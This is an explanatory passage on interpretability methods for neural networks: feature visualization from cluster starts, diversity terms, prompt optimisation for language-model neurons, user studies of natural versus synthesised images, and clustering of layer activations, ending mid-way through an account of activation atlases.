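*Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016) uses clusters only to choose the starting points for optimisation. The network was CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet, and the algorithm for an output unit such as "bell pepper" has six steps.

1. Run the class's roughly 1,300 training photographs through the network and record the fc7 activation vector of each, which has 4,096 numbers.
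2. Reduce each vector to 50 numbers with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions along which the vectors vary most.
3. Place the photographs on a two-dimensional map with t-SNE, an algorithm that tries to keep near neighbours close together.
4. Divide the map into ten clusters with k-means.
5. For each cluster, take the 15 photographs nearest the centroid and average them pixel by pixel.
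6. Run activation maximisation from each of the ten mean images, using total variation and random shifts to keep the results smooth.

The centroid in this method is a point on the map, not an activation vector, and is used only to select the 15 photographs. From step 6 onward, only the gradient of the objective can keep the image near its cluster.

For a hidden unit, the photographs are the 1,000 that activate it most out of 50,000 in a separate validation set, or patches of them if the unit takes input from only part of the image. The activation vectors come from the unit's own layer. In the third convolutional layer, for example, each vector has 384 numbers. Nguyen and colleagues also tried only the top 25 to 150 photographs but saw no improvement in the optimised images.

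As usual with clustering, the number of clusters is hard to choose. Setting k = 10 produces ten starts whether the unit has two facets or 20. Gaps on the t-SNE map also do not reliably show how different two groups are, because t-SNE preserves neighbourhoods better than distances.

Nguyen and colleagues averaged 15 photographs because that worked better than 1, 50, 100 or 200. Averaging 15 photographs shrinks details that vary independently between them by a factor of about four (the square root of 15), while anything they share stays at full strength. The mean image for "milk can" had a blurry brown surface, which optimisation turned into a table with a milk can on it. Starting from mean images also gave more natural colours than earlier methods.

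Nguyen and colleagues offer two explanations for this success. The mean image may supply a general layout of colours, or it may contain faint copies of all 15 photographs, and optimisation recovers one or more of them. The optimised images often did not follow outlines still visible in the mean image. For example, the finished cheeseburger and milk can were smaller than their outlines. This favours the first explanation, although Nguyen and colleagues do not consider the evidence conclusive.

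### Where the starts led

For many output units, the ten starts produced recognisably different images. The images for the "bell pepper" unit showed a single red pepper on a white background, groups of red peppers, yellow peppers and green peppers on the plant. Those for the "movie theater" unit showed rows of seats inside and the front of the building by day and by night.

Some facets of the "grocery store" unit were rows of fruit, and the network assigned two of these images a higher probability of showing custard apples and figs than of showing a grocery store. Optimisation without a penalty would almost certainly have made "grocery store" the top class, because it is easy to push a network towards any chosen output. The starting point and the penalty together therefore strongly influenced the result.

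Facets became more diverse in deeper layers. In the first two layers, images from different clusters looked much the same. From the third layer they began to differ in rotation, pose and colour, then in the number of objects, and finally in the type of scene, such as a close-up of an ostrich's face and a distant view of two ostriches. Nguyen and colleagues chose the published examples by hand and judged the differences by eye, so these comparisons don't measure how many facets each layer's units have. Part of the trend may also come from receptive field size, since a first-layer unit responds to too small a patch for much variety.

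To see what happens between facets, they blended pairs of training photographs from different clusters in varying proportions. Optimisation from a blend usually converged to one facet or the other instead of producing a mixture. Similarly, in the two-peak example, no start between the peaks stays there. The result kept the colours and the type of scene, but not details such as the number of ostriches.

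Even an unblended photograph did not always keep its facet. For the "fishing reel" unit, a start from one photograph led to a close-up of a reel, while a blend further along the series produced a fisherman against water and sky. Stuffed or sliced peppers turned into whole ones. Nguyen and colleagues suggest three possible reasons:

- stuffed and whole peppers share so many details that the start has too little influence;
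- the network never learned to associate stuffing with peppers;
- whole peppers are so common in the training data that their basin is much larger.

The first and third explanations would mean that optimisation missed a real facet, while under the second there was no such facet to find.

The clearest failures were in fc6 and fc7. Optimisation turned both a white photocopier and a truck into a yellow dog. Another unit in fc6 responded strongly to turtles, scuba divers, sharks, bells, human faces and trucks, but almost every starting image turned into something like a turtle wearing goggles. The same could happen when an output unit was optimised from photographs outside its class. For example, a mean image made mostly from photographs of wild dogs, cows and giraffes turned into ostriches when optimised for the "ostrich" unit.

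A unit could still have several facets despite results like these, because a facet need not have its own peak. For example, the activation 6 − (x − 2)² has a single peak at x = 2. The inputs 1 and 3 both give an activation of 5, and ascent from either leads to 2. Photocopiers and trucks could similarly lie on different sides of one peak, with the yellow dog at the top. But the unit might instead detect one thing that all its top examples share. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the turtle unit might respond to a curved outline like a pair of goggles. They used two methods that mark which pixels contribute to an activation, but the marks were too noisy or too varied to settle the question.

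Different results do not prove that a unit has different facets. If the unit ignores the background, optimisation tends to change it little, so the result may keep the blue or green of its starting image. A useful control would be to start from mean images with colours similar to the originals, made from photographs that do not activate the unit. If these produced equally varied results, the variety would come from the starting images rather than the unit.

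Adding a penalty for moving away from the mean image's activation vector in a late layer such as fc7 might stop optimisation from drifting after it starts from that image. Nguyen and colleagues tried this, but their preliminary experiments showed no improvement.

### Rewarding differences between the results

*Feature Visualization* describes starting from mean images as having had limited success. It proposes optimising several images at once, without clusters, and adding a diversity term that rewards differences between them.

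The term compares the images by which channels are active together. For each image, the program calculates a Gram matrix G, whose entry for channels i and j is

Gᵢⱼ = Σ layer[x, y, i] × layer[x, y, j],

summed over all locations (x, y). It writes each matrix out as one long list of numbers and calculates the cosine similarity between every pair of images. The diversity term is minus the sum of these similarities, so it is highest when the images have little in common.

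The Gram matrix ignores position, as these invented activations for a layer with two channels and two locations show.

| Image | Location 1 | Location 2 | G₁₁ | G₁₂ | G₂₂ | Similarity to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 0) | (0, 1) | 9 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | (0, 1) | (3, 0) | 9 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | (1, 0) | (0, 3) | 1 | 0 | 9 | 0.22 |

B is A with the locations swapped, so the term treats them as identical. C uses the channels in different proportions, so it counts as different. The term therefore doesn't reward drawing the same object in another corner, but it can reward changing the texture or the style.

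Diverse images can correct a mistaken first impression of what a unit responds to. For one InceptionV1 unit, ordinary activation maximisation produced an image with eyes and downward curves, like the top of a dog's head. With the diversity term, some images had no eyes and one had upward curves, which suggested that the unit mainly responds to fur. The dataset examples were broadly consistent with this, and included a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. For a unit in a later layer, the diversity term produced images of several kinds of ball.

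Rewarding inputs for being different can also create differences that have nothing to do with the unit. Suppose we optimise two inputs to the unit with the single peak at 2, and add the distance between them to the objective. They end at 1.5 and 2.5, which looks like two facets although there is only one peak. Optimisation with this reward can also miss a facet that has its own peak. In the two-peak example, inputs that start at −0.6 and −0.4 both move towards the right-hand peak and again end at 1.5 and 2.5. Starting from a cluster of examples near −2.5 would have led to the missing peak.

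*Feature Visualization* reports that irrelevant details such as eyes can appear in the images, and that its images of balls did not cleanly separate footballs from golf or tennis balls. It acknowledges that dataset-based methods can separate a unit's facets more naturally, but they may be less helpful for predicting how the network will behave on different data.

The 2019 survey by Nguyen and colleagues describes two other ways to get varied results. Researchers can add random noise at every step, which can move the image out of a basin, or activate a second unit at the same time. Maximising "candle" together with "castle" gives a castle on fire, while "candle" with "piano" gives a candle standing on a piano. Adding a second unit offers more control than random noise, but the researcher has to choose that unit, and the resulting scene may not occur in the inputs the first unit receives in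 practice.

### Starting from a single photograph

Optimisation that starts from a real photograph instead of noise begins with an image that already looks natural. But if the penalty is weak, optimisation can add faint noise that strongly activates the unit while leaving the photograph looking almost unchanged. The result is an adversarial example, an input altered slightly so that the network responds very differently. The 2019 survey's example is a picture of a school bus that a network labels "ostrich" after a small change.

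Starting optimisation from an image could mislead someone who is looking for facets. Unit 2 in the toy table has an activation of only 0 or 1 for violins. If a few hundred steps raise this to 15 while the picture still looks like a violin, they might wrongly conclude that the unit detects violins. Any photograph could produce a false facet in the same way.

A penalty on the distance from the original photograph does not solve the problem, because adversarial changes are small by that measure. In the earlier example, changing all 154,587 numbers by 0.01 moves the image a distance of 3.9 (the square root of the sum of the squared changes). Changing a patch of 50 by 50 pixels by 0.5 in each colour moves it 43. The penalty would therefore penalise the noise less than a visible change that a person could interpret.

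Smoothness and random shifts work better because they remove the fine patterns that adversarial changes depend on. When Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune started from single photographs of ostriches with these controls, optimisation redrew the birds completely. This avoids the adversarial result but loses the details of the photograph.

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) starts from a photograph and exaggerates whatever in it activates the chosen feature, so the result explains the unit's response to that image rather than the unit as a whole. A particular combination of image description, random transformations and penalties produced natural-looking images that resembled both the photograph and the feature. *Feature Accentuation* also reports that the network processes these images along a natural circuit, meaning through internal steps like those it uses for ordinary photographs. This matters because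 an adversarial image may activate the unit through unusual steps.

### Searching over text

Gradient ascent does not work directly on text, because there is nothing between one token and the next in the vocabulary. A program has to replace whole tokens instead. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, developed a method called Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), which maximises

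f(t) − (λ/n) Σ H.

Here f(t) is the activation for a text t of n tokens, and H is the surprisal of each token, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it. The second term serves as R(x) by penalising gibberish, and λ sets its strength.

1. Start with eight random texts of 12 tokens each.
2. Use the gradient to estimate which 512 tokens would be the best replacements at each position.
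3. Make 32 variants of each text by replacing one token with one of these candidates.
4. Run the model on all 256 variants and keep the best one for each of eight values of λ.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 300 rounds. Every 30 rounds, discard all the texts but one, to help the search escape from local maxima.

Thompson and colleagues ran this 60 times from different random starts on one neuron in Pythia-12B, an open language model. The highest activation in a run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. Above 5, the neuron responded almost only to phrases such as "for example" and "i.e.", but many other kinds of text gave activations up to 5. Someone who saw only one of the weakest runs could easily have missed the neuron's clearest function.

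Replacing one token at a time can also get a search stuck. Suppose a neuron responds to a word that the model splits into two tokens, with an activation of 9 for the whole word and 0 for either half. If the text contains neither half, adding one doesn't raise the activation and makes the text less fluent. Thompson and colleagues note that searches from different random starts get stuck in very different places, which gives the results some diversity.

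Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, tested the effect of the start more directly, using 50 SAE directions in Gemma 2 2B. They ran a search like EPO, but without the fluency penalty, three times from one text written by a language model and three times from one string of random tokens. The model-written start led to a higher activation in 62% of comparisons. This advantage is modest, given that they chose these two texts for being the best and worst of six starts in an earlier test. With only one text of each kind, the experiment can't show that model-written starts are better in general.

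Runs from the same start also differed, typically by 20% of the highest activation found in a dataset, because the search chooses its replacements partly at random. One run from each cluster would therefore not be enough to tell whether two starts lead to different results.

ADAPT, Cardoso and colleagues' method, builds its own starting texts. It begins with single tokens, adds tokens to which the model assigns high probability, and keeps the texts with the highest activations. It does this in three separate groups, and texts in one group can't displace those in another, so one early success can't dominate the search. On 486 SAE directions, ADAPT reached a higher activation than the search without a fluency penalty in 70% of cases, and than EPO in 79%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the starting texts, because ADAPT also changes how the search replaces tokens.

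Another option is to move the search to a new place partway through. In *ContextBench*, Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) found that EPO often got stuck even with random restarts, and they tested two changes to it. In the first, GPT-4o wrote variations on EPO's texts every 50 rounds. In the second, a model that can fill gaps anywhere in a text rewrote parts of it every 15 rounds, while the quarter of the tokens with the highest activations stayed fixed. Both changes can replace several tokens at once, so the search can escape a text that it could improve only by changing two tokens together. Among reasonably fluent texts, the second version reached higher activations than plain EPO on 60% of SAE directions and lower ones on 37%.

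Clusters of texts could also supply starting points, but a researcher would have to use a real excerpt, such as the one nearest each centroid, rather than a mean as with images, because an average of several tokens is usually not a token. EPO accepts starting texts from the user, although Thompson and colleagues used only random ones in their experiments. The fluency penalty might help keep the excerpt readable, but it would not keep it in its original facet, since a fluent text about something else would score just as well.

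## Natural examples compared with synthesised images

Since 2020, several groups have measured whether people learn more about a unit from its top photographs or from images synthesised to excite it.

### The case for each

The main argument for synthesis is that it can separate what activates a unit from the things that usually accompany it. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, give the example of a unit that detects feathers. The photographs that activate it most would probably show whole birds. Gradient ascent is unlikely to draw a beak unless the beak raises the activation. Synthesis can also produce things the dataset lacks. *Feature Visualization* adds that it can answer questions a fixed set of photographs may not, such as how an image would have to change for a second unit to respond as well.

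The main argument for photographs is that the network processes them in use. A synthesised image may excite a unit through a pattern that no real input contains. Photographs also show both moderate and extreme responses of a unit, and people are used to looking at photographs.

Many methods fall between these two. *Feature Visualization* arranges them by how strongly they constrain the image, from optimisation with no penalty at one end to dataset examples at the other. Stronger constraints make the images more realistic and more closely connected to real use, but also let in misleading correlations from the dataset. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) works near the realistic end. It adjusts an image until the activations in earlier layers have the same distribution as those for real patches that strongly excite the unit, rather than maximising the unit's activation. It also weights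 these earlier activations by their relevance to the unit, to keep irrelevant features, such as grass, out of a beak detector's image. Participants in a user study found the resulting images easier to understand than those from older synthesis methods. But because the images imitate real patches, they are likely to share the dataset's gaps.

A single pass through a dataset finds the top examples for every unit at once, whereas synthesis has to be run for each unit. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes activation maximisation as needing less computation than a search through a dataset. That may be true for one unit, but it is a weaker argument for synthesis when there are many. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel needed between two and 90 minutes on one graphics card to synthesise a single batch of images for a unit. Even at two minutes each, the roughly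 7,000 units of InceptionV1 would take almost ten days.

### Choosing between two photographs

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) compared natural and synthesised images on InceptionV1. In each trial, a participant saw two photographs, called the queries, and had to choose the one that strongly activated a certain channel. The standard display also had nine reference images on one side showing what activated the channel most, and nine on the other showing what activated it least. These references were either photographs or images synthesised with the method from *Feature Visualization*.

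The first experiment had 10 participants, all familiar with convolutional networks, and covered 45 channels. The second had 23 participants and 80 channels, and also tested displays with fewer references. The margins in the table are two standard errors.

| Experiment | References | Correct with natural references | Correct with synthetic references |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Nine highest, nine lowest | 92 ± 2% | 82 ± 4% |
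| Second | Nine highest, nine lowest | 91 ± 3% | 72 ± 4% |
| Second | One highest | 73 ± 4% | 65 ± 5% |

Guessing would be right half the time, and participants who saw no references did little better. Assuming participants either knew the answer or guessed, they knew it in 84% of the first experiment's trials with natural references and 64% of those with synthetic ones. When they were right, they answered 3.7 seconds faster on average with natural references, and they were more often very confident.

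Synthesised images therefore helped, but less than photographs did. The size of the photographs' advantage is less certain, because it nearly doubled in the second experiment with the same display but different channels and participants.

Expertise made no significant difference in the second experiment, which had 10 experts and 13 lay people. Both groups did better with photographs. With so few people, the experiment could have missed a modest difference between the groups.

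Borowski and colleagues also tested whether synthesised images do better on the kind of channel that publications tend to show. Of the 45 channels in the first experiment, nine had been picked by people as easy to interpret, mostly from the appendix of *Feature Visualization*. Participants scored slightly higher on these than on random channels. The difference was not significant for either kind of reference alone, but it was when the two were combined (p = 0.035). Photographs still helped more than synthesised images on the hand-picked channels.

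On some channels, one kind of image failed, though the averages don't show it. On one channel, four of the ten participants chose correctly with synthetic references, while nine did with natural ones. On another, the numbers were reversed. These are the most extreme of 45 channels, with ten answers each, so chance probably made the differences look larger than they are.

### What the choice measures

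The queries came from the extremes of the activation range. With nine references, the strong query ranked between 91st and 110th out of 50,000 photographs, and the weak one was among the 20 lowest. Borowski and colleagues chose these extremes to measure the best performance people could reach. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how well people would do with the thousands of photographs in between.

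Natural references also resemble natural queries in ways that may have nothing to do with the unit. If the references and one of the queries all show a bird on a branch, a participant can choose that query without knowing whether the unit detects birds or branches. A synthesised image containing only feathers might show the cause more clearly but make the match harder to see. Borowski and colleagues reply that explanations are meant to help people understand how units behave on natural inputs. This is a good defence of the task as a test of prediction, but someone can predict a response correctly without knowing its cause.

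The synthesised images also activated the channels about ten times as strongly as the photographs did. Borowski and colleagues tried to remove this difference by stopping the optimisation early, but the resulting images had little contrast and hardly any recognisable features, so they would not have made the comparison fairer.

Participants can also succeed by ruling out the wrong query. Several told Borowski and colleagues that the low-activation references had been important to their decisions. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured how well this strategy works by replacing the top references with photographs from the middle of the ranking, which carry almost no information about what excites the unit. People were still right 60.0% of the time for units in ResNet50 and 53.6% of the time for units in a vision transformer, which processes an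 image as a sequence of patches.

Some of the accuracy in this task therefore comes from knowing what a unit does *not* respond to. That probably doesn't explain the whole advantage of photographs, because they also did better in Borowski and colleagues' displays without low-activation references.

### Covering part of a photograph

Testing what causes a unit to activate requires changing one part of an image while keeping the rest. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) did this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a unit of InceptionV1 and covered a square of 90 by 90 pixels in each, about a sixth of the picture. They placed the square where it reduced the activation most in one copy and where the activation stayed highest in the other. Participants had to choose the copy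 that activated the unit more.

Both copies come from the same photograph, so overall resemblance to the references helps participants much less. They have to work out what the references have in common and then see which copy still shows it.

There were five groups of 50 online participants. One group saw nine synthesised references, another saw nine photographs, and a third saw five photographs and four synthesised images. A fourth saw photographs blurred everywhere except in the most important patch, and the last saw no references. Accuracy was 60% without references and between 66% and 68% with any of the four kinds of reference. Only the group without references differed significantly from the others. The two lead researchers also took the test and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the online participants.

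Simple rules that ignore the unit did almost as well. Choosing the copy with the main object less covered gave 63%, as did choosing the copy where the square hid the more uniform area.

This result counts against the main argument for synthesis. If synthesised images isolate causes, they should have had an advantage here, and they had none. Photographs lost their advantage too, which fits the suspicion that it came partly from resemblance. But the experiment could easily have missed a small difference, since even the best references added only about seven points and the margins of error were three to five. The square is also coarse enough to cover a bird's feathers and beak together, and then knowing which of the two matters doesn't help.

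Newer synthesis methods might do better. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) introduced MACO, which keeps the strength of each spatial frequency at the level of a typical photograph. The paper also reports a similar covering test that recruited 191 people. All the references in that test were synthesised images, so it can't show whether any synthesis method works better than photographs.

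### More networks and harder choices

In their 2023 study, Zimmermann and colleagues returned to the task of choosing between two different photographs and extended it to 767 units from nine networks. They collected more than 130,000 answers, of which 76,000 passed their quality checks. Photographs helped more than synthesised images for every network they tested with both. They did not test synthesised images for the vision transformers because they found no sound method of producing them for those networks.

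One of the networks was a ResNet50 trained to resist adversarial examples. Such a network should be less sensitive to faint noise, so optimisation should produce clearer images. People did better with its synthesised images than with those from the ordinary ResNet50, but photographs were still far more helpful.

Bigger networks and larger training sets didn't make units easier to understand. With natural references, people were right about 80% of the time for all nine networks, and none was easier than InceptionV1, the oldest design among them.

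The score of 80% depends on extreme queries. For two of the networks, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test with less extreme queries and the same references. They first took the strong query from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. Such a photograph still activates the unit strongly, but about 13,000 of ImageNet's 1.3 million training photographs activate it more. Accuracy dropped sharply with natural references and fell almost to chance with synthetic ones. With natural references, accuracy dropped further when the queries came from the 95th and 85th percentiles.

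It might be unfair to expect the most strongly activating references to explain these weaker responses, because a unit may respond to different things at different activation strengths. Zimmermann and colleagues argue that this is unlikely, since the distributions of activations had a single peak and tapered off smoothly. That is weak evidence, because the toy table's dogs and violins activate unit 1 equally strongly and so would also form a single peak. La Rosa and colleagues also found units in ResNet18 that respond to different concepts at different strengths. Some of the drop may therefore come from references that show only part of what the unit responds to.

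People's confidence also predicted their accuracy less well with synthesised images. Confident answers were right more often than unsure ones for almost every network when people saw photographs, but for at most two networks when they saw synthesised images. A person who finds a synthesised image convincing may therefore have little reason to trust that impression.

### Does the network process both kinds alike?

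All these experiments depend on what people can see in the images. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, looked inside the network instead. They reasoned that a synthesised image for the "cat" unit should activate many of the same earlier units as photographs of cats. If it activates the "cat" unit through different earlier units, it is a poor guide to how the network recognises real cats.

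They tested this on the output units of InceptionV1, where the class that each unit should detect is known. At each layer, they calculated the rank correlation between the activations for two images. They made three comparisons:

- photographs of the same class (r₁);
- photographs of different classes (r₀);
- a synthesised image and photographs of its class (r).

They then rescaled the third result as

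(r − r₀) / (r₁ − r₀).

A score of 1 means that the synthesised image is as similar to the class's photographs as they are to one another, and a score of 0 means that it is no more similar to them than photographs of another class are. For example, if r₁ is 0.50, r₀ is 0.30 and r is 0.32, the score is 0.1.

The similarity scores were close to zero through the first two thirds of the network, where a synthesised image of a cat was about as similar to photographs of cats as a photograph of a pizza would be. The scores rose in the last third, but similarity near the end doesn't show that the network processed the synthesised and natural images in the same way.

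Geirhos and colleagues conclude that synthesised images do not explain how networks process natural ones. Their evidence supports a narrower conclusion more firmly, because their measure covers all of a layer's activations, including those that contribute nothing to the "cat" score, such as activations for sofas and lawns. Photographs of cats and pizzas also share ordinary lighting and texture that a synthesised image may lack, and this similarity raises r₀ but not r. A synthesised image could therefore score near zero even if it activated the units that matter most for recognising cats. Counting only activations that contribute to the class score would be a better test. Images optimised from a photograph may also score higher, since *Feature Accentuation* reports that the network processes them much as it does natural ones.

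A second argument from Geirhos and colleagues applies even to a perfect synthesised image. Such an image shows which input activates a unit most, but little about how the unit responds to other inputs. Suppose the input is a single number x from 0 to 1. Unit A's activation rises almost to 1 as soon as x is above 0 and reaches 1 at x = 1. Unit B's activation stays near 0 until x is almost 1 and then rises to 1. Both activations are lowest at x = 0 and highest at x = 1, so someone who knows only these extremes can't tell the units apart. At x = 0.5, however, A's activation is close to 1 and B's is close to 0, so predicting the same value for both would be wrong by at least about half the range for one of them.

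Geirhos and colleagues proved that, for neural networks in general, no way of interpreting the two extremes can guarantee a smaller error than always guessing the middle of the range. The proof concerns the worst case, so it doesn't contradict the experiments in which people did better than chance. It is also consistent with the steep drop in accuracy when the queries became less extreme. The top few photographs have the same limitation, but a researcher can add photographs from the rest of the range.

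### Using both

Judging by the experiments, natural examples are the better starting point for predicting how a unit will respond to ordinary photographs. Synthesised images are most useful when the top photographs have several things in common and a researcher needs an idea of which one matters. Geirhos and colleagues similarly recommend using them to explore a network rather than to confirm a hypothesis, and always alongside other evidence such as dataset examples.

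For the possible feather unit, the photographs suggest birds, but a synthesised image might show only feathers. The researcher can then test whether the unit responds to feathers or birds with natural photographs that show one without the other, such as a feather duster and a close-up of a bird's feet. If the duster activates the unit and the feet don't, feathers are the better explanation.

Just showing both kinds of image side by side may not help. In the covering test, participants did no better with a mixture of photographs and synthesised images than with either kind alone, although the mixture gave them fewer images of each kind. Colin and colleagues combined the two more fully in a later experiment on SAE directions from six vision transformers. People saw a synthesised image, nine top photographs and heatmaps of where the direction was active in each. They then clicked on the part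 of a new photograph where they expected it to be active, or described it in words.

The median scores for clicking ranged from 71 to 86, depending on the network, on a scale where chance is 50. People had clearly learned something, but the experiment can't show which kind of image they learned it from. They were most confident when describing directions from DINOv2, the network with the lowest score for clicking, so confidence was a poor sign of understanding even when people had all three kinds of evidence.

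Photographs are also a useful check when several runs of synthesis give different images. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) synthesised images for a model of the brain, including its version of an area known to respond to faces. The image with the highest activation was not clearly the most face-like, so the paper recommends choosing an image by eye. That is reasonable when neuroscience has already established what the area responds to, but if a unit's function is unknown, a researcher may pick the image that fits a favourite theory. It would be safer to keep all the images, write down what the unit might be responding to in each, and test every possibility on photographs that were not among the unit's top examples.

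The two kinds of evidence can still conflict after such a test. If the synthesised image shows feathers but photographs of feathers don't activate the unit, feathers alone don't explain its response to natural images. The synthesised image may activate the unit through a pattern too fine for people to notice, or the unit may need feathers in a setting that the photographs lacked. Pasting feathers into several natural scenes would help decide between these explanations.

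## Grouping a whole layer's activations

Comparing photographs with synthesised images helps a researcher who already has a unit to study. Someone who wants to know what a whole layer represents has no unit to start from, and ranking inputs one unit at a time can miss inputs with an unusual combination of activations. For example, if a seventh photograph in the toy table had the activations (5, 5, 5), it would not be among any unit's top four examples, even though no other row has a similar combination.

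The alternative is to collect the layer's activation vectors for many inputs and look for groups among them. These groups can reflect patterns over many units, including patterns in which no unit is near its maximum. But the researcher has to decide which vectors to collect, how to rescale them, how to measure the distance between them and how many groups to allow.

### Nouns and verbs in a small network

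The approach is much older than today's language models. Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, trained a small recurrent network to predict the next word of a text. The network read one word at a time and combined it with a copy of its own previous state. The text was 10,000 sentences of two or three words, such as "woman smash plate", built from a vocabulary of 29 words. Each word was represented by a list of 31 numbers, all 0 except for a 1 in a position unique to that word, so the inputs for "cat" and "mouse" were no more alike than those for any other two words.

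After training, Elman ran the text through the network again and recorded a vector of its 150 hidden units' activations at each of about 27,000 words. He averaged the vectors for each of the 29 distinct words over all its contexts. He then arranged the 29 averages in a tree using hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly joins the closest vectors or groups.

The tree had one main branch for verbs and one for nouns. The verbs divided according to whether they required a direct object, could take one or never took one. The nouns divided into animate and inanimate, with smaller branches for humans, large animals, small animals, breakable things and food.

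A colleague, Tony Plate, warned Elman that averaging alone could create such a tree. The hidden vector depends on the current word and the words before it. Words of the same category follow the same kinds of words, so their average vectors could be similar even in an untrained network. Elman therefore clustered all the individual vectors instead of averaging them. The upper part of the tree stayed the same, and no occurrence of a word appeared in another word's branch. This only partly answers the worry, because the upper part of the tree still depends on comparisons between whole branches, each containing a word's full range of contexts.

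In another experiment, Elman replaced "man" throughout a new text with "zog", a word the network had never received, without training the network further. The average vector for "zog" took the place in the tree that "man" had occupied. Since the network had learned nothing about "zog", the preceding words must have determined its position. Clustering the same network's vectors before training would show how much of the tree came from learning.

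Chater and Conkey (1992) repeated the experiment in *Finding Linguistic Structure with Recurrent Neural Networks*. Averaging the activations by the current word separated nouns from verbs poorly, while averaging by the next word worked much better. They also obtained clusters very similar to the network's without using a network, by calculating from the text how likely each word was to follow each other word. The clusters therefore show that the network had learned the statistics of its text, but not that it had learned anything more.

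### Preparing the vectors

Modern networks produce far more vectors than Elman's. Using vectors from every location of an image would fill the dataset with near-duplicates, so researchers can take one location from each image or average over locations. In text, they can use every token, but a large share of the vectors will then come from common words and punctuation.

The next problem is that a language model's vectors usually share a large offset from zero, which makes the cosine similarity between almost any two of them high (Rumbelow, 2026, *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability*). Suppose a layer has two units, and its average activation vector over the whole dataset is (10, 10).

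| Pair of vectors | Cosine similarity | After subtracting (10, 10) |
|---|---|---|
| (11, 10) and (10, 11) | 0.995 | 0 |
| (11, 10) and (9, 10) | 0.995 | −1 |

Before the subtraction, all three vectors point almost directly towards (10, 10), so the two pairs look equally similar. Afterwards, the vectors in the first pair are at right angles, and those in the second pair point in opposite directions.

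A raw cosine similarity therefore means little without a baseline. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) gives an example in which two random words have an average similarity of 0.99. In that case, two uses of the same word with a similarity of 0.95 are less alike than the average random pair.

*Improving Text Generation Evaluation with Batch Centering and Tempered Word Mover Distance* (2020) reports that subtracting the average of the whole corpus brings the similarity of random words close to zero. Subtracting each sentence's own average instead would also remove what its words have in common, such as their topic. *IsoScore* (2021) shows that centring brings the similarity close to zero whatever the shape of the data, so a similarity near zero is not evidence that the vectors are spread evenly through the space.

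Centring alone has no effect on Euclidean distance, because subtracting the same vector from two points leaves the difference between them unchanged. It matters when the researcher then scales every vector to length 1. Rumbelow does both, replacing each vector a with

φ(a) = (a − μ) / ‖a − μ‖,

where μ is the centre. Between two vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity, so k-means on the rescaled vectors groups them by direction.

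Scaling discards how far each vector was from the centre. In the example, (10.1, 10) and (20, 10) both become (1, 0), although the first barely differs from the average and its direction may come from noise. The discarded distance may also matter to the model. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) describes a method that learns a fixed set of vectors to stand for a model's activations. Initialising those vectors with ordinary k-means gave concepts that mattered more to the model's predictions but were less coherent in meaning than those from spherical k-means, which compares only directions.

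A few units can also dominate the comparison. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found that a few "rogue dimensions" largely determine the cosine similarity between any two tokens. *IsoScore* reports that the average values of GPT-2's units range from about −32 to 198. Centring removes these averages, but a unit that varies over a wide range will still outweigh the others. Dividing each unit's values by their typical size gives the units equal weight, but also amplifies units that hardly vary.

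k-means is biased towards clusters of similar size, because splitting a large, spread-out group often lowers the sum of squared distances more than separating a small one. Suppose 1,000 vectors lie evenly along a line from 0 to 10, and ten vectors of a rare kind lie at 15. With two clusters, keeping the rare vectors separate gives a sum of about 8,300. Splitting the common group in half and adding the rare vectors to the nearer half gives about 2,600, so minimising the sum puts the rare vectors in a cluster with common ones.

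In language, a few words are very common and most are rare. *Recovering the Zipfian Distribution in Unsupervised Term Discovery* (2026) compared ways to cluster segments of speech into words in three languages. Methods that build clusters by joining or linking similar segments recovered the words better than k-means in every case. But they scaled poorly to large datasets, which helps explain why k-means remains popular.

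There is no standard way to choose the number of clusters. *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* (2022), which clustered BERT's token vectors from the bottom up, used 1,000 clusters per layer to avoid having many with more than 1,000 tokens or many with fewer than five different words. A close fit to the data is not a reliable guide to the right number. In an informal test on Pythia-70M, a small language model, k-means with thousands of clusters accounted for 72% to 87% of the variance in the activations. A tentative run on random numbers gave 70% to 85%, so a close fit may be weak evidence that the activations form groups.

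A researcher can avoid choosing a number of clusters by picking one activation vector and looking at the inputs whose vectors are nearest to it. The short article *Mechanistic interpretability through clustering* does this for a small model trained to add four-digit numbers. The neighbours show separate stages at which the model selects digits, adds them and accounts for the carry. But this method needs a starting vector, so it can't give an overview of a layer.

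### The activation atlas

*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* gives such an overview by turning the activations of one layer into a map of synthesised images. The procedure for InceptionV1 has five steps.

1. Collect a million activation vectors, each from a random location (away from the edges) in a different photograph.
2. Place the vectors on a two-dimensional map with UMAP, an algorithm that, like t-SNE, tries to keep near neighbours close together.
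3. Draw a grid over the map and average the vectors in each cell.
4. Synthesise an image for each average.
5. Label each cell with the class that its vectors support most.

A sample of 100,000 vectors was often enough. The choice of photographs matters more, because the map can show only activations in the sample.

Step 4 is a variant of inversion that matches the direction of the average vector rather than its exact values. Let v be the cell's average and h the activation vector that the synthesised image produces. Maximising the product h·v would make h large, but h could also contain a lot of activity unrelated to v. The atlas therefore maximises

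(h·v) × cos(h, v)ⁿ,

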